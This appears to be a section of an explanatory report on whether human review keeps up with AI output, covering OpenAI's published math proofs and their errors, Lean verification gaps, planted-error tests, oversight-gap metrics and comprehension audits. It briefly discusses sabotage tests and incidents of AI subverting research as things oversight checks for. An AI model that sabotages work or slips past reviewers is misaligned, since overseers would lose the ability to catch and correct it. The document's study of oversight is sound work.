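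Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Readers have to rely on people to check the proofs of the other results.

A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at OpenAI, as the company does, while Infobae's report credits outside experts. If only outsiders noticed the error, that would cast doubt on the company's own checks.

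The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they reflect only the errors people had found and corrected within a day, so 2% isn't the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

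Evaluation of most of these manuscripts has hardly begun. On 26 October OpenAI announced a later result, a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Outsiders can't begin to evaluate it yet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

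### Substitutes for an expert's verdict

A formal proof is the most reliable substitute, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they wanted answered and that the written paper contains the same argument. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how mismatches can arise. The problem asks whether the equations describing moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that they don't and published a paper with a Lean proof.

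*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code isn't a faithful translation. For one intermediate result, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the main result stands, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger estimate will be relying on a claim that no computer has checked.

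Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. All ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, had Lean proofs, but experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Most professional work, such as legal advice or a plan for an experiment, can't be written as a theorem.

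Planted errors work outside mathematics, and the share that reviewers catch also gives an estimate of how many real errors there are:

real errors in total = real errors found / share of planted errors found.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 24 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimate is 24 / 0.6 = 40 real errors, of which 16 remain. But if real errors are only half as easy to find, there are 80, and 56 remain. Nobody can rule this out without knowing what the undetected errors look like. People can also only plant errors they can think of, so the test is least informative about work beyond their understanding.

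Consistency checks can reveal errors even when nobody knows the answer. If a model gives a 40% chance that a law will pass by 2028 and a 30% chance that it will pass by 2030, at least one forecast is wrong. Counting contradictions gives a minimum number of errors. If 80 out of 1,000 separate pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 80 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. The count doesn't give a maximum, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Bowman and colleagues' assistant did about leadership styles. Training a model to be consistent would also remove the contradictions without necessarily removing the errors.

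Sometimes people can judge work by waiting to see what happens, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program crashes. These outcomes can reveal mistakes by even the best experts, but they come too late for whoever had to approve the work. They also make recent work look more reliable than it is, since a program approved last month has had less time to crash than one approved last year. Some faults never show up in the record. For example, a program with a security weakness that no attacker has found yet has the same record as a sound one.

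Researchers can also score evaluators who have little time or information against a better-equipped group, as some sandwiching experiments do. When experts can't supply the answer, the better-equipped group may also be wrong, so the comparison shows only how much the verdicts change with extra help. For example, treating FrontierMath's second review as ground truth would have led to the conclusion that about 5% of the approved problems were faulty, but a later review found errors in 42%.

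### More work than people can review

AI may produce more work than humans can review long before the work becomes too hard for them to evaluate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this argument about the companies that build the most advanced models in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They report that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Mathematicians may face a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although some of that rise may come from authors being more open about it.

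Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to describe the problem. They say that people have oversight of research and development to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI outputs for errors. Then

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

The oversight gap differs from the evaluation gap, which is about how accurate verdicts are. If reviewers see only a tenth of the outputs but judge all of those correctly, the evaluation gap on those outputs is zero, but the oversight gap may be large.

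Suppose a team makes 100 software changes a week, each change needs half an hour of review, and the reviewers have 50 hours a week. The oversight achieved then equals the oversight needed. If AI triples the number of changes, the team needs 150 hours of review but still has only 50, so the gap is 100 hours. Automation could also narrow the gap by freeing people from other work, providing better review tools, or making fewer errors than people do.

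Hours are only a proxy for oversight, which has no natural unit. Companies and governments will also disagree about how much oversight they need. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on whether the need is rising or falling, and propose 14 metrics that could be read together.

| Metric | What it would show about oversight |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Nothing directly |
| 2. AI compared with people and with human–AI teams | Need |
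| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Capacity |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Need |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Nothing directly |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Capacity |
| 7. AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Need and achievement |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Achievement |
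| 9. Defects in AI outputs, by level of review | Need and achievement |
| 10. Real incidents of AI subverting research | Need |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Capacity and achievement |
| 12. How companies divide their computing power | Nothing directly |
| 13. Computing power as a share of research spending | Nothing directly |
| 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Need |

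Capacity means the ability to oversee, which a company may have but not use. Four of the metrics track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving, and don't directly measure oversight.

Metric 3 is a form of planted-error test. A company would tell an AI system to insert a hidden weakness or manipulate a result, then record how often the company's usual checks caught the sabotage. The test would give a detection rate measured against a known ground truth. But a system told to commit sabotage may not behave like one that does so unprompted, and the company has to run the test in a closed environment that may differ from real work.

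Chan and colleagues' Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the gap between AI capability and human evaluation. A company would take a random sample of AI outputs and record who or what reviewed each output, what defects people found, how serious the defects were, and whether people found them during review or only later. A defect found after approval is a confirmed false approval. Of the metrics they recommend for tracking oversight, Chan and colleagues say this one would take companies the most effort. It also depends on later checks, which may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

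### Why steady review figures can mislead

In the example above, reviewers with 50 hours for 300 changes could check a third of the changes properly or spend ten minutes on each. If they chose ten minutes each, every change would still have a review, and a company that counted reviews would see no gap.

Bodkin and colleagues found signs of this in public software projects. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before merging. Their data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Between early 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, and the nine months to June 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%.

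Another person still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its early 2024 level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, it fell to 36% of that level. If these figures applied to the typical contributor, whose code had almost tripled, the total number of comments would have stayed level or risen by up to 30%. That would be consistent with reviewers giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code.

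However, fewer comments don't prove that review got worse. AI may write longer but more routine code, and automated checks may now catch faults that people used to point out. Most pull requests had no line-by-line comments from people, so the rate depends on a minority. The evidence of less oversight is clearer for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes per quarter. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell only to 40% when Bodkin and colleagues looked just at projects that were active throughout.

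A company might instead point to its merge rate, the share of changes that reviewers accept, and its revert rate, the share of merged changes that developers later undo. Both rates can stay flat as output doubles even if review hasn't kept up, as the invented numbers below show. In this simplified example, reviewers never reject a sound change and developers undo only faulty ones.

| | Before | After output doubles |
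|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 350 |
| Faulty changes rejected in review | 70 | 140 |
| Faulty changes merged | 30 | 210 |
| Faulty changes later undone | 10 | 20 |
| Merge rate | 93% | 93% |
| Revert rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 60% |

The false approval rate doubles and seven times as many faulty changes get through, but the company's merge and revert rates don't change. The merge rate stays flat because reviewers miss a larger share of a larger number of faults. The revert rate stays flat because developers notice only about a tenth of the merged faults, down from a third. That drop is plausible if the people who would notice faults later are the same people who now have too much to review.

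A company would also see flat rates if review quality had held steady. To check whether it had, the company would have to plant errors, or give a random sample of approved changes to reviewers with more time and see what they find.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers' understanding as well as the work. They note that Claude led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, where leading means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. That person can approve the result without understanding it.

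In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it in advance. The people responsible must then explain it at short notice and without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, as in a thesis defense. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important part. They need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and know the findings reasonably well. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do this reliably.

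The auditor would grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team had fixed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw earlier releases. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

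Auditors can check only a sample. If a share *f* of all work would fail and they choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if it is 5%, that takes 90 audits. Finding a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. If four of 17 audits failed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%, and even if all 17 passed, the result would still be compatible with a rate of 16%.

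These audits would show whether somebody understands the work, but a person who understands it may still miss its errors. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could probably have explained many of the programs they wrongly approved. On the other hand, a team with thorough tests can safely rely on code it hasn't read. Bodkin and colleagues see the audits as an addition to other safety checks, and expect people to read their work more closely if they know someone may ask about it. But auditors have to understand the work without relying on AI for their judgment, so they can't audit anything that no expert understands. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading standards immature.

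### What companies publish about their reviewers

To know whether evaluation is keeping up with AI capability, outsiders would need to see the same evaluator error rate measured the same way each year. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. In October, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that no leading AI company had published measures of how well people understand the work of its AI agents.

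OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out and how often people step in to correct it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the intervention rate comes closest of these figures to measuring human understanding. But an engineer may step in because they have read the code and found a mistake, or only because the program crashed. If the rate falls, the AI may be making fewer mistakes, or people may have stopped looking for them.
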